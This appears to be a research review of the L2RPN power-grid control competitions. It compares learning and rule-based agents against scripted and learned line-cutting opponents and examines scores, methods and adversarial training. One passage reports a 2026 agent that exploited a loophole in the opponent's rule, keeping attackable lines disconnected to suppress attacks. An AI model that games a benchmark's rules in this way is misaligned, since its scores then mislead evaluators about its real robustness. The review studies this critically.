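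In the later editions, the attacks also tested whether an agent could warn a human operator in time. In 2021, an agent could raise an alarm when it had little confidence in its actions, but the alarm counted only if it came between 60 and 10 minutes before the blackout. If an attack brought the grid down in less than ten minutes, any alarm after the attack was too late, and the agent could not have known that the attack was coming. In the Île-de-France competition, agents had to raise an alert when they did not expect to cope with a line failure in the next hour. An agent could do this by judging how vulnerable the grid was, without guessing when the opponent would strike.

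## How the competing agents coped with attacks

An agent that finished all 24 test weeks of the 2020 robustness track at ordinary cost would have scored 80. The winner, an agent from the Chinese technology company Baidu, scored 59.26. About 15 participants did better than the organisers' own rule-based agent, which scored around 25.

### The 2020 leaderboard

Marot and colleagues list the final scores. These are the first six:

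| Place | Agent | Team | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rl_agent | Baidu | 59.26 |
| 2 | binbinchen | Huawei | 46.89 |
| 3 | lujixiang | State Grid of China | 44.62 |
| 4 | djmax008 | Geirina | 43.16 |
| 5 | tlEEmCES | A team from Germany | 41.38 |
| 6 | jianda | A team from Singapore | 39.68 |

Some of these points were easy to earn. Omnes and colleagues tested a baseline that only reconnects lines, as soon as the rules allow, and it scored 10.76 against the opponent. An agent had to relieve overloads to score more.

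Halfway through the competition, Baidu's agent was stuck at about 45 points, level with its two closest rivals. Ten days before the end, the team introduced an evolutionary training method, which tests many slightly altered copies of a neural network and favours the alterations that improve results. Marot and colleagues credit this method with a gain of ten points.

The scores also depend on luck, because the opponent picks its times and lines at random. In their own runs, Omnes and colleagues report scores of 61.05 for Baidu's agent, 52.42 for binbinchen and 45.00 for lujixiang. In *Managing power grids through topology actions*, Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023) ran several agents 30 times each on the 24 test weeks, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the simulator's random choices. Their best agent's score ranged from about 42 to 59. In the competition, only 5.5 points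 separated second place from fifth, so different attacks could easily have changed the order. Baidu's lead of more than 12 points is harder to explain by luck.

All of these scores come from tests against a scripted opponent. Learned opponents later cut the performance of winning agents by over 90%, according to *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021).

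### What the agents did after an attack

All of the top ten agents tried out actions in the simulator before using them, and eight of the ten used reinforcement learning. Huawei's team published its code, so binbinchen is one of the best-documented examples. As Lehna and colleagues describe it, the agent handled an attack as follows:

1. It checked the loading of every line. If all lines were below 90% of their limits, it left the substations alone, even though a line was missing.
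2. If a line had reached 90%, a neural network ranked 208 possible substation changes from most to least promising.
3. The agent simulated these changes in that order and carried out the first suitable one.
4. Five minutes later, it checked the loading again and, if necessary, made another change.
5. When the attack was over and the simulator lifted its block, the agent reconnected the line.

The agent saved computing time for emergencies by testing changes to the grid only when a line was close to its limit. Testing all 208 changes takes about a third of a second at the speed of the organisers' fast simulator, which is nine times the average time available per step.

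Only one of these five steps, the ranking, was learned. To draw up the list, Huawei's team had a program simulate all 66,918 possible substation changes whenever a line exceeded 92.5% of its limit, and carry out the best one. The team kept the changes the program chose most often. This gave 146 changes from ordinary operation and another 62 from runs in which the program also disconnected important lines to imitate the opponent.

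Baidu's agent worked in a similar way. According to van der Sar and colleagues, its neural network assigned a probability to each action on a reduced list, and the agent then chose among the most probable actions by comparing their overload risk. It could also redispatch, using a few actions the team had picked by hand. State Grid's entry combined two agents with different strategies, according to its developer, lujasone, in *A winning approach of NeurIPS_2020_L2RPN_Comp*.

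The fifth-placed team, tlEEmCES, did not use reinforcement learning. Its agent simulated topology actions from a fixed, ordered list and calculated any redispatch with a conventional optimisation method. It finished only 5.5 points behind binbinchen, and Marot and colleagues concluded that this limits how much of the results can be credited to machine learning.

The leading agents therefore divided the work between rules and learning roughly like this:

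| Decision | How the agents made it |
|---|---|
| When to intervene | Hand-written loading threshold |
| Which topology actions to consider | Search in the simulator, sometimes with selection by hand |
| Which of these to try first | Learned by most agents; fixed order in tlEEmCES |
| Whether to carry out an action | Simulation and a hand-written test of line loading |
| When to reconnect a line | Hand-written rule |
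| When to restore the original layout | Hand-written rule in Baidu's agent and lujixiang |

Four of the top five agents could redispatch generators as well as change the grid's topology. The fifth, Binbinchen, used only topology actions. Marot and colleagues think redispatching was probably necessary in the toughest weeks, despite its cost.

For each of the top three agents, over 70% of interventions consisted of a single substation change, after which the agent went back to waiting. Baidu's agent made the most substation changes over the 24-week test, with 299, or only about a dozen a week. The agents lujixiang and binbinchen made 296 and 173.

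The agents differed more in their longer interventions. A remedy that involves several substations has to be carried out in steps, and the first steps may not relieve the overload on their own. More than 20% of the sequences by Baidu's agent had two or three changes, and the longest had six. Lujixiang sometimes made as many as 15 changes in a row. Marot and colleagues believe that a good list of actions and the learned ability to plan sequences made the biggest difference between the agents.

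A threshold rule makes an agent react to attacks rather than prepare for them. If every line is loaded below 90%, binbinchen does nothing, even if losing one particular line would cause a severe overload. Omnes and colleagues suspect that binbinchen and lujixiang mainly repaired the damage after an attack, but found that Baidu's agent also kept the grid in a state that could better withstand one.

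### The 6 a.m. attack in scenario dec12.1

The organisers examined one December week, dec12.1, in detail. Baidu's agent and lujixiang both survived its first two attacks. In the third, at 06:00 on 11 December, the opponent disconnected line 26–30, a very high-voltage line that supplied many of the consumers in one corner of the grid.

The power shifted to smaller lines leading into the same area. Some overloaded immediately and others had little capacity left, so a change that relieved one line could easily overload another. Demand also kept rising until 10:00, which caused new overloads while the agent was still dealing with the earlier ones.

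Baidu's agent took 20 actions during the four hours, an average of one every 12 minutes. The actions involved seven substations and included sequences of three to five coordinated changes. It was the only agent to keep the grid running until the attack ended.

Marot and colleagues call some of these sequences "super-human" because human operators find it hard to study combinations of more than three actions. The term is based on their judgement of what people can do, since they did not have human operators play the same scenario.

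The agent did not finish the week because a later attack caused a blackout. The organisers thought that a human could most probably have dealt with that attack, though this judgement is also untested. If they were right, an agent that survives a very difficult attack may still fail against an easier one. The organisers concluded that such an agent would be more useful as an operator's assistant than as a fully autonomous controller.

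### The nine unfinished weeks

Every agent failed to finish the same nine of the 24 test weeks. Seven of these were among the ten weeks from November to March, when high consumption loads the grid more heavily. The other two were among the 14 weeks from April to October.

Marot and colleagues looked at the grid at the moment of each blackout and sorted the weeks by what might have saved it:

| Organisers' assessment | Unfinished weeks |
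|---|---|
| Tough, but feasible with topology actions alone | One each in January, April, October and November |
| Feasible only with redispatch as well | One each in February, March and December |
| Nearly impossible with the actions available | One in November and one in December (dec12.1) |

The organisers thought an agent would have needed options that the competition did not offer, such as controlling voltages or deliberately disconnecting some consumers, to get through the two nearly impossible weeks.

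They describe dec12.1 as a nearly impossible week, yet they also think a human could have handled the attack that ended it. Both could be true if they imagined a human operator with the additional options of a real control room, but they do not explain this.

Baidu's agent averaged 59.26 points over the 24 weeks, and at least nine of those points must have come from weeks in which it outlasted the do-nothing agent but still had a blackout. No agent gained any of the extra points for cutting energy losses, so a finished week was worth 80 points. Baidu's agent left nine weeks unfinished, so it can have completed at most 15, which would contribute 50 points to the average.

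How good such a score is depends on how many of the weeks it was possible to finish, which the leaderboard doesn't show. If only the two nearly impossible weeks were actually impossible, a perfect agent would earn 73 points from the other 22 weeks, plus some credit for delaying the blackouts in those two. If all nine were impossible, it would earn only 50 points from the rest, plus partial credit, and Baidu's agent might have been close to the best possible.

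An attack that no agent can survive lowers the score just as a mistake does, although the agent may have done everything right. A low score can mean that the agent overlooked a remedy, that none existed, or that one existed hours earlier, before the agent moved the grid into a fragile state. In the third case, inspecting the grid at the moment of the blackout could wrongly suggest that the attack was unsolvable.

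If an agent survived an attack, the attack was survivable from the state the grid was in when that agent faced it, but an attack that defeated every agent may still have been survivable. Without Baidu's entry, the 6 a.m. attack on line 26–30 would have looked impossible to survive too. Marot and colleagues acknowledge that it is often hard to tell in advance which scenarios are feasible, and they treat the best agents' results as a way to find out.

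The adaptability track had clearer cases. In three of its unfinished weeks, many lines were already overloaded before the agent had made any decision, and the organisers proposed filtering out such scenarios in future. Filtering would not be enough in the robustness track, where the danger depends on the week, the random attacks and all the agent's earlier actions.

Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, met the same problem of interpretation on the larger grid of the 2022 competition. They ran three agents through 1,662 scenarios ten times each and analysed the roughly 40,000 runs that failed, about four in five. In the largest group, with 39% of the failures, an average of more than five substations differed from their original layout one step, or five minutes, before the end. The most heavily loaded line was then at only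 103% of its limit on average, so the grids looked almost healthy judging by line loading alone.

### Later agents on the 2020 test

Lehna and colleagues started their 30-seed comparison from Huawei's rule-based agent, which had served as the teacher for Huawei's learned agent. They added two hand-written improvements. The first is an N-1 rule: the agent simulates each candidate action together with the loss of each of several important lines and prefers the action whose worst case is least severe. The second restores the original layout of the substations when all lines are below 80% of their limits. They also trained an agent that used the same additional actions and the same rule for restoring the layout.

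| Agent | Average score | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert system from RTE | 26.45 | 16.95 to 35.96 |
| Huawei's original rule-based agent | 38.44 | 30.46 to 47.42 |
| With the N-1 rule | 41.88 | 34.54 to 51.61 |
| With the N-1 rule and restored layout | 48.90 | 41.80 to 58.23 |
| Learned agent with both improvements | 49.12 | 41.82 to 58.69 |

Restoring the layout added seven points, twice as much as preparing for the loss of a line. The learned agent scored 0.22 points higher than the best rule-based agent, a difference that is not statistically significant. It chose its actions faster, which could matter on a larger grid with more actions to test.

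Huawei's own competition results are therefore weaker evidence for learning than they seemed. The team's rule-based agent scored 44.69 and its learned agent 52.42, but better rules might have closed part of that gap without any learning. Lehna and colleagues could not repeat the comparison because the original learned agent performed poorly with the newer version of Grid2Op they used.

Winter was again the hardest season in the new runs. The only weeks the learned agent finished with all 30 seeds were the two in May and the two in July.

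*PowRL* (Chauhan, Baranwal and Basumatary, 2022) reports a score of 61.48 on the 2020 test, slightly above Baidu's 61.05. The difference is far smaller than the effect of changing the seed, and in a second set of results, labelled "offline", Baidu's agent led by 61.06 to 59.69. The PowRL agent used only topology actions, from a list of 240. The organisers may still be right that certain weeks require redispatch, but PowRL roughly matched the winner's average without it.

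### Results in later competitions

The 2021 competition used the same grid and again included attacks. Van der Sar and colleagues report that the winner built on Baidu's earlier agent and added a fixed order of emergency measures. If a single topology action did not remove an overload, the agent tried a sequence of them, and then redispatch. If a blackout still threatened in the next step, it simulated disconnecting further lines. The second-placed agent used no learning to control the grid. It simulated all 208 actions from Huawei's list and carried out the one that left the lowest maximum loading.

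In their paper on that competition, Marot and colleagues note that the two best agents failed seven of the same scenarios. The agents used different lists of actions, so a gap shared by both lists is a less likely explanation. The scenarios may have been infeasible, but the agents could also share a weakness, since both wait for a high loading before they act.

It is unconfirmed whether the published scores for the 2022 test environment include attacks. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) reports average scores over 20 seeds of 37.91 for a simple agent that simulates its options and 41.81 for one that searches for a suitable overall layout of the substations. The paper's own agent, which learned by imitation, performed about 17% better than the simple agent. The simple agent survived a median of 1,014 steps, about half a week, while the do-nothing agent lasted 229 steps,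 or 19 hours.

LJN, one of the leading agents of 2023, prepared for attacks more explicitly. According to van der Sar and colleagues, its developers compiled its list of topology actions from three separate searches: one for actions to use during ordinary overloads, one for actions to use after an attack, and one for actions that would reduce the effect of a possible attack in advance.

The most detailed recent results come from the 2026 edition, AI4RealNet, which used a grid with 186 lines. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that completed 189 of the 208 scenarios (91%) in the final test and scored 64.39. Scores from this edition are not comparable with those of 2020, because a fifth of the score now depends on how much of the available renewable energy the agent uses.

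The agent collected candidate actions from a library and from optimisation methods, simulated each one ten minutes ahead, and compared the resulting overloads, wasted renewable energy and redispatch costs. It had no learned decision rule. It also prepared the grid for planned maintenance and had a rule that exploited the opponent.

The opponent had a separate list of attackable lines for each of three regions, 22 lines in total. In each region it attacked about every 32 hours, for an average of two hours. But it skipped an attack if any line on that region's list was already out of service. The agent therefore kept one attackable line in each region disconnected whenever the grid could apparently operate without it. This trick would not have stopped the 2020 opponent, which chose among the attackable lines still in service.

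Krame Kadurha and colleagues measured the effect in 764 scenarios of their own:

| Agent | Scenarios completed | Attacks carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Complete agent | 706 | 62 |
| Without deliberately opening lines | 679 | 2,378 |
| Only reconnects lines | 92 | 3,513 |
| Does nothing | 152 | 1,226 |

The complete agent's 92% completion rate is a poor measure of how it copes with attacks, because it faced fewer than one attack per ten scenarios. The second row is a better measure, since that version of the agent faced about three attacks per scenario and still completed 89%. However, it also avoided some attacks by continuing to delay certain reconnections.

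The rule let the agent complete 60 scenarios that it would otherwise have failed, but the agent failed 33 others that it completed without the rule. Krame Kadurha and colleagues point out that an opponent able to choose another line could take advantage of the weakened grid.

The same loophole helps explain why reconnecting lines, which had earned points in 2020, was worse than doing nothing in this test. The do-nothing agent left an attacked line disconnected, which prevented further attacks in that region, while reconnecting the line made the region attackable again.

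Krame Kadurha and colleagues had tried machine learning in earlier versions of the agent. A learned component that suggested additional actions did not measurably improve performance, and the best learned ranking only matched the hand-written one. A neural network that chose actions directly, without comparing them in simulation, performed worse after training than before. The team also trained models to predict which action would keep the grid alive for the next 40 to 200 steps after a line loss. Given one action that led to survival and one that did not, the models ranked the better action higher only 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

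## Opponents trained to find the most damaging line

The 2020 competition did not use a learned opponent, because it lacked reliable and varied agents to train one against. Omnes and colleagues left the idea to future work.

In 2021, Alexander Pan and four colleagues trained opponents against some of the best agents from the two 2020 competitions. They describe the method in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*. *Automating Power Networks*, a workshop paper by Pan, Lee and Zhang on the same work, claims to give the first evidence that learned opponents are effective against agents that run power networks.

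### How the opponent learns

In the competition, the opponent followed a fixed rule while the agents learned. Pan and colleagues reversed this. They froze a finished agent, so that its neural network no longer changed, and treated it as part of the environment. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The opponent receives the state of the grid, including the topology, generation, demand and line flows.
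2. It picks an attackable line, and the simulator disconnects that line.
3. The frozen agent sees the changed grid and responds.
4. The opponent receives the negative of the agent's reward.
5. After a batch of such experience, the training program adjusts the opponent's neural network to make the choices that worked better than expected more likely.

For the last step they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method. Policy-gradient methods adjust a program's choices directly, without first learning to estimate the reward from each possible action. PPO discourages large changes in a single update, which keeps the training stable.

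In the notation of the organisers' game, the opponent looks for

ψ = argmin over ψ of E[ Σ R_t | π, ψ ]

where π is the frozen agent. This is the organisers' second equation with the best possible agent replaced by the agent under test. The goal is therefore the same as that of the "oracle opponent" in Grid2Op's documentation, but the learned opponent relies on experience from training instead of simulating every option before it attacks.

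The agent's reward at each step is a constant minus the operating cost, and it drops to zero after a blackout. Because the constant equals the cost of a blackout, the agent gets a positive reward for every step the grid survives, and the opponent gets an equal negative one, so the opponent does best by ending the run early. Training also discounts later rewards by 1% per step, so an event 50 steps ahead counts about 60% as much as an immediate one, and an event a day ahead counts less than 6%. The opponent therefore has little reason to weaken the grid slowly for a blackout two days later.

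This opponent differs from the competition's in two ways that matter for the results. The organisers wanted attacks spread fairly evenly across the lines, but this opponent's reward does not discourage it from cutting the same line every time. Its listed actions are also all lines to disconnect, with no option to wait, so it seems to learn which line to attack but not when.

### White-box and transfer attacks

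The paper defines two kinds of attack, which differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the parameters of the agent's policy, the numbers inside its neural network. Pan and colleagues concede that this access may be unrealistic, but they treat the white-box attack as an upper bound on the strength of a learned opponent.

In a black-box transfer attack, the attacker does not have the target agent's parameters. The attacker trains a different agent, trains an opponent against it, and then uses that opponent against the target.

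The method uses less inside knowledge than the name "white-box" implies. The opponent learns only by cutting lines and observing what happens, which, according to a caption in the paper, requires only black-box access to the agent. An attacker would need a copy of the agent to practise against, but would not have to read its parameters. An opponent that did use the parameters might be stronger, so the results are not a true upper bound.

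### Results against the two competition winners

Pan and colleagues tested their opponents on ten scenarios, each lasting up to 864 steps, or three days. An opponent could attack once every 50 steps, or roughly every four hours, and could target about a sixth of the lines. The researchers excluded lines whose disconnection caused an immediate blackout.

The researchers attacked two winning agents. One was the KAIST agent, named after a South Korean university. It had won the WCCI competition, which had no opponent. The other was Baidu's 2020 winner, which the paper calls the PARL-agent. For comparison, they also ran both agents without attacks and against two scripted opponents, one that picked lines uniformly at random and one that favoured heavily loaded lines.

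| Opponent | KAIST agent, 14 substations | KAIST agent, 36 substations | Baidu's 2020 winner, 36 substations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 813 steps | 738 steps | 864 steps |
| Random | 343 | 55 | 104 |
| Load-weighted | 322 | 44 | 155 |
| Learned | 160 | 35 | 7 |

Without attacks, Baidu's agent completed every scenario. Against the learned opponent it lasted an average of 35 minutes.

Random attacks alone caused most of the loss in survival time. They shortened the Baidu agent's survival by 760 steps, which is 89% of the 857-step reduction caused by the learned opponent. For the KAIST agent, the share was 97% on the larger grid and 72% on the smaller one. Most of the loss therefore came from the agents coping badly with frequent line losses of any kind. This is less surprising for the KAIST agent, which had won a competition that had no attacks, than for the Baidu agent, whose team had been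 able to practise against an opponent.

Baidu's agent still survived about 15 times as long under random attack as against the learned opponent. For the KAIST agent and the larger grid, the learned opponent's advantage over the load-weighted one is doubtful. The gap between 44 and 35 steps survived is only slightly larger than its statistical uncertainty. The scores differ more clearly, at -69.7 and -80.8 on a scale from -100 to 100. But in another set of runs in the same paper, the KAIST agent lasted 46 steps against the learned opponent and 44 against the load-weighted one, and the scores were also close.

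Favouring heavily loaded lines did not reliably make the attacks more dangerous either. Baidu's agent lasted about 50 steps longer against the load-weighted opponent than against the random one, a difference well beyond the reported errors. The learned opponent can also consider the spare capacity of neighbouring lines, because it receives the state of the whole grid. In an example on the 14-substation grid, it disconnected the line between substations 2 and 3 and pushed three other lines above their limits, whereas a random attack typically overloaded none.

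In each test, Baidu's agent averaged a reward of about 900 per step survived. The learned opponent's attacks barely changed the agent's reward per step while the grid was running, so almost all of the lost reward came from earlier blackouts.

The paper's headline figure of a drop of over 90% is correct for the larger grid, where survival fell by 95% for the KAIST agent and by 99% for Baidu's. On the 14-substation grid, the KAIST agent's survival fell by 80%.

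### When the first attack came

An average survival of 7 or 35 steps is hard to reconcile with one attack every 50 steps. According to the paper, the opponents also "cannot immediately attack", which seems to mean that the first attack comes at step 50. If so, Baidu's agent would have survived at least 50 steps in every scenario, because it never had a blackout without attacks.

Pan and colleagues do not explain this. The simplest reading is that the opponent cannot attack at the first step, and that the 50-step wait applies only between attacks. In the competition, too, the first attack could come long before a full cooldown had passed. Alternatively, they may count survival from the first attack, although they define survival as the length of safe operation before a blackout.

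Both readings are consistent with the paper's finding that in most runs the learned opponent needed only one attack to cause a blackout. A cascade can develop within seven steps. In one of the paper's examples, the opponent disconnects the line between substations 9 and 10, and one step later the line between substations 4 and 5 is overloaded. By the sixth step the problem has spread to several lines, and a blackout follows soon afterwards.

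The KAIST agent's runs lasted 35 steps on average, but it may have failed at once in most scenarios and survived several attacks in a few. For example, nine runs of 7 steps and one of 287 would average 35.

If the first attack did come near the start, the result mainly shows that Baidu's agent could not handle losing one line chosen to cause damage within the first half-hour of a scenario. The agent would have had hardly any time to move the grid into a safer state, so the test barely measured its ability to prepare for attacks, which Omnes and colleagues considered one of its strengths.

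### Why the attacks were harsher than the competition's

The competition allowed one attack every 288 steps on average, so attacks in the 2021 experiment came nearly six times as often. A three-day scenario could include about 17 attacks instead of three.

Even the random opponent was far more dangerous than the competition's opponent. Baidu's agent survived 104 steps against it, long enough for two or three attacks. The competition's opponent attacked once a day, so if the agent had usually failed by the third attack there, it would have had a blackout by the end of the third day, and its average score could hardly have exceeded 34. It scored 59.

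The frequency of the attacks is one likely cause. The paper does not give the length of an attack, but if each one lasted four hours, as in the competition, a line was out of service for 48 of every 50 steps. The agent then had ten minutes to reconnect it before the next attack disconnected another line. If it did not, it would have to cope with two missing lines, and later perhaps three.

Reconnecting lines matters much more when there is an opponent. Van der Sar and colleagues tested agents with and without hand-written rules for switching lines. The rules made no significant difference without an opponent, but when there was one, the agents reconnected lines about three or four times per episode.

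The choice of attackable lines may also have played a part. The 2021 experiment's list was about as long as the organisers' list of ten maintenance lines, but the paper does not name the lines and mentions excluding only those whose loss caused an immediate blackout. That exclusion would not remove lines whose loss causes a blackout a few steps later, whatever the agent does. At least some of the attacks on the KAIST agent must have been survivable, because a version retrained against the learned opponent lasted much longer. There is no such comparison for Baidu's agent.

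The 7-step figure therefore can't be used to estimate how Baidu's agent would have fared against a learned opponent in the competition. That would require training an opponent on the organisers' ten lines, under their cooldown, and running it for the full week.

### Opponents trained on one agent and used on another

For the transfer test, Pan and colleagues used three agents on the same grid: the KAIST agent, the Nanyang agent, which had finished third in the WCCI competition, and a much weaker baseline called the D3QN agent. They trained three opponents against each agent. Every opponent then attacked each of the three agents three times, and the researchers kept the lowest score, so the table shows bad outcomes rather than typical ones. Each cell gives the steps survived, with the score in brackets. An agent that does nothing and is not attacked scores 0.

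| Opponent trained against | KAIST agent attacked | Nanyang agent attacked | D3QN agent attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 790 (47.9) | 451 (2.7) | 128 (-80.5) |
| KAIST agent | 18 (-81.7) | 98 (-64.9) | 27 (-91.2) |
| Nanyang agent | 118 (-49.2) | 186 (-50.6) | 27 (-92.2) |
| D3QN agent | 444 (-23.1) | 409 (-6.8) | 25 (-94.1) |

The attacks transferred between agents. An opponent trained only against the KAIST agent cut the Nanyang agent's survival from 451 steps to 98. The researchers conclude that their opponents had learned which lines are critical to the grid, rather than how to exploit one agent's particular weaknesses. They also point out that a grid operator could not protect an agent just by keeping its code secret.

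How well an attack transferred to other agents depended on the agent used for training. Opponents trained against the D3QN agent shortened the Nanyang agent's survival by only 9%. The D3QN agent has a blackout after about half a day even without attacks, so almost any choice of line looks successful against it, and the opponent gets little training against competent responses. This supports the organisers' concern in 2020 that they would need reliable agents to train a good opponent.

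Without attacks, the KAIST agent scored 47.9 and the Nanyang agent scored 2.7. But against the opponents trained on the KAIST agent, the Nanyang agent lasted 98 steps and the KAIST agent only 18. The researchers see this as evidence that an agent that performs better under normal conditions can be less robust. They suggest that the Nanyang agent may have benefited from combining two agents and choosing between their actions, but they did not test this.

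The comparison is not entirely fair to the KAIST agent, because those opponents were trained against it. Other opponents were trained against the D3QN agent rather than either of these two, and the results against them are mixed. The Nanyang agent scored better, -6.8 to -23.1, but the KAIST agent survived slightly longer, 444 steps to 409. The results do show that the KAIST agent's large lead disappears under attack. It is less certain that the Nanyang agent is more robust in general, and without attacks it scored barely better than doing nothing.

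### How close the opponents came to the worst attack

The table shows that training did not always find the most damaging line. The Nanyang agent ran for 186 steps against opponents trained on it, but only 98 against opponents trained on the KAIST agent. An agent that survives a learned opponent may therefore still have a weakness that the opponent missed.

It is also unclear how much the opponents' choices depended on the state of the grid. The three opponents trained on the D3QN agent all produced the same result against the KAIST agent, with a standard error of zero. This could happen if all three had learned a simple rule, such as always cutting the same line first. If so, an opponent that always cut the most critical line might have done about as well, but Pan and colleagues compared theirs only with scripted opponents that chose at random.

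A limited version of the oracle, which needs no learning, would have been a useful comparison. It could simulate the loss of each of about ten lines only until the next attack. A scenario with 17 attacks would then take about 8,500 simulated steps, or roughly 14 seconds on the organisers' fast simulator, plus the agent's computing time. This version could miss cases where one attack sets up the next, but it would show whether the learned opponent had overlooked an obvious target.

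Learning has a clearer advantage on larger grids or when each attack disconnects several lines, because the number of options grows quickly. With 59 lines, there are 1,711 possible pairs and 32,509 groups of three. A trained opponent can choose among many options almost immediately, but it would have to learn which are dangerous from a small sample of them.

### Opponents in later research

Few later Grid2Op studies appear to have built directly on the 2021 experiment. Researchers have often used scripted opponents instead, some of them harsher than the competition's. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) uses an opponent that can attack any line on the grid, strikes at fixed intervals and targets heavily loaded lines. The opponent is meant to represent an evolving natural disaster, and its rule does not adapt to the agent.

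Other papers kept the random choice of line. *Advanced proximal policy optimization strategy* (2024) describes an agent trained with PPO against a randomised opponent that does not learn. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), the opponent picks from a fixed list and has a cooldown between attacks. The line is reconnected automatically when an attack ends, whereas in the competition the agent had to reconnect it.

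*Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) includes an opponent on a 118-substation grid but not on the 36-substation grid. Results on a grid derived from the robustness track therefore do not necessarily measure how an agent copes with attacks.

A learned opponent would be particularly useful against agents that exploit a scripted opponent, such as the 2026 agent that prevented attacks by keeping certain lines disconnected.

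Power engineers also use mathematical optimisation to look for the most damaging lines to disconnect. *Sparse Neural Approximations for Bilevel Adversarial Problems in Power Grids* (2025) treats this as two nested problems. In the outer problem, an attacker chooses which lines to disconnect to maximise unserved demand. In the inner problem, the defender redispatches power plants to minimise it. Because each attack is tested against the best available redispatch rather than one particular agent, the method can help to distinguish attacks that no redispatch could have handled from those an agent handled badly. It would not make this distinction conclusively for L2RPN agents, because they can also change the grid's topology. Exact solutions take too long to compute on realistic grids, so researchers use neural networks to approximate the physics.

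In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) alter the information the agent receives instead of disconnecting power lines.

In all of the 2021 attacks, the agent stayed fixed while the opponent learned. Once the agent changes, what the opponent learned may be out of date. Pan and colleagues formulated the problem of training both together but left it to future work, partly because earlier experiments in other fields had found that such training was slow and did not make agents more robust. The University of Oldenburg's *Putting smart agents through their paces* describes a project that trains both together. The researcher Veith and his team pit an agent that operates a system, such as a power grid, against an "evil twin", so that each has to respond to the other's new tactics.

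## Whether training against an opponent made agents more robust

The organisers of the 2020 robustness track hoped that practice against their opponent would teach agents to cope with disconnected lines. Marot and colleagues concluded that training with an opponent had produced "a more robust and eventually better performing agent". They based this on agents from two competitions that were almost identical apart from the opponent, but the agents came from different teams and differed in many other ways, any of which could explain the result. In 2021, Pan's team ran a more direct test by retraining a single agent against several opponents.

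### Agents built with and without an opponent

Omnes and colleagues took three leading agents from the robustness track and one, zenghsh3, from the WCCI competition earlier that year, which had no opponent. They ran these four agents and a baseline that only reconnects lines on both competitions' tests.

| Agent | Opponent available in training | Score without attacks | Score with attacks | Drop |
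|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu's 2020 winner | Yes | 71.21 | 61.05 | 14% |
| binbinchen | Yes | 63.97 | 52.42 | 18% |
| lujixiang | Yes | 73.73 | 45.00 | 39% |
| zenghsh3 | No | 58.21 | 19.10 | 67% |
| Only reconnects lines | Does not learn | 25.75 | 10.76 | 58% |

The attacks reduced zenghsh3's score by two thirds. The robustness-track agents lost much less of theirs, and they also beat zenghsh3 without attacks in the competition it was built for. Omnes and colleagues take this as a sign that training against an opponent works, but they admit that one strong WCCI agent is not enough for a firm conclusion.

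Under attack, lujixiang lost 29 points, which was closer to the 39 lost by zenghsh3, the agent built without an opponent, than to the 10 lost by Baidu's winning agent. Agents whose teams all had the opponent can differ this much, so a single agent from the other competition cannot show what the opponent contributed. According to Omnes and colleagues, lujixiang scored high without attacks because its energy losses were low, but it failed one scenario even then.

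The agents also came from different teams, which used different methods at different times. Teams in the robustness track could learn from the WCCI competition, and the organisers released the code of its winner, KAIST, while the later competition was still running. KAIST also entered the robustness track and did not do well, but Marot and colleagues note that it did not participate actively.

Comparing Baidu's winner with zenghsh3 avoids part of this problem, because both agents came from Baidu. The gap between them was 13 points without attacks and 42 points with them. The late switch to evolutionary training, which gained the winner about ten points, can explain only part of the increase. But the two agents may differ in many other ways, such as their lists of actions and hand-written rules.

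It is also unclear how much the robustness-track agents learned from the opponent. Every team could practise against it, but a team that expects attacks can prepare without any training, for instance by adding useful remedies to its agent's list of actions. Huawei's team did this when it found 62 of binbinchen's 208 substation changes by disconnecting important lines. The comparison therefore measures the effect of building an agent for a competition with attacks, and adversarial training is only one part of that.

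### Why the percentage drops are unreliable

In each competition, a score of zero is the score of the do-nothing agent, which faced attacks in only one of them. The two scales therefore have different zeros, so a percentage drop from one competition's score to the other's is not meaningful.

The drops in the table probably understate the damage from the attacks, because an agent's score also depends on how long the do-nothing agent survives. Suppose attacks shorten the do-nothing agent's survival from three days of a week to one, while another agent survives five days in both cases. The other agent scores about 40 without attacks, for cutting the blackout from four days to two, and about 53 with them, for cutting it from six days to two. Its score rises by a third, although it survives no longer.

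The upper part of the scale also seems to differ, with a finished scenario apparently worth less in the WCCI test than in the robustness track. In the robustness track, an agent that finished a scenario at ordinary cost scored 80. Omnes and colleagues single out lujixiang for failing one scenario in the WCCI test, which suggests that the other robustness-track agents finished them all, but Baidu's agent scored only 71 in that test and binbinchen 64. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, the 2021 study by Pan's team, similarly includes an agent that completed every scenario without attacks and scored 56.3.

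If so, the drop from 71 to 61 greatly understates the change. Baidu's agent may have finished every WCCI scenario, but it left at least nine of the 24 weeks unfinished in the robustness track.

Scenario length may have contributed to this. Pan and colleagues report that scenarios in the WCCI competition lasted at most 864 steps, or three days, which is less than half the length of a week-long robustness test. An agent with the same chance of failure every day would finish fewer of the longer scenarios even without attacks on the grid.

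These problems affect the size of the drops more than the order of the agents, because all the agents were given the same two tests. Under attack, zenghsh3 scored 26 points less than the weakest of the three robustness-track agents. Luck is unlikely to explain this gap, because when Lehna's team later varied only the random seed, its best agent's scores differed by at most about 17 points. The comparison is fairly good evidence that zenghsh3 was less robust than those three agents, but weak evidence about why.

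### How the N-1 reward measures preparation

A competition score reflects many things, including how an agent handles ordinary overloads. Omnes and colleagues therefore used a separate measure, the N-1 reward, to assess whether the grid could withstand losing a line at any given moment.

At each step, they simulate the loss of every attackable line in turn. A line gets a stability score S of 1 if its loss causes no overload anywhere, and 0 if it causes at least one. They then sort the scores from worst to best and add them up with decreasing weights:

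R = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + wₙSₙ

wⱼ = exp(−λ × (j − 1) / (n − 1))

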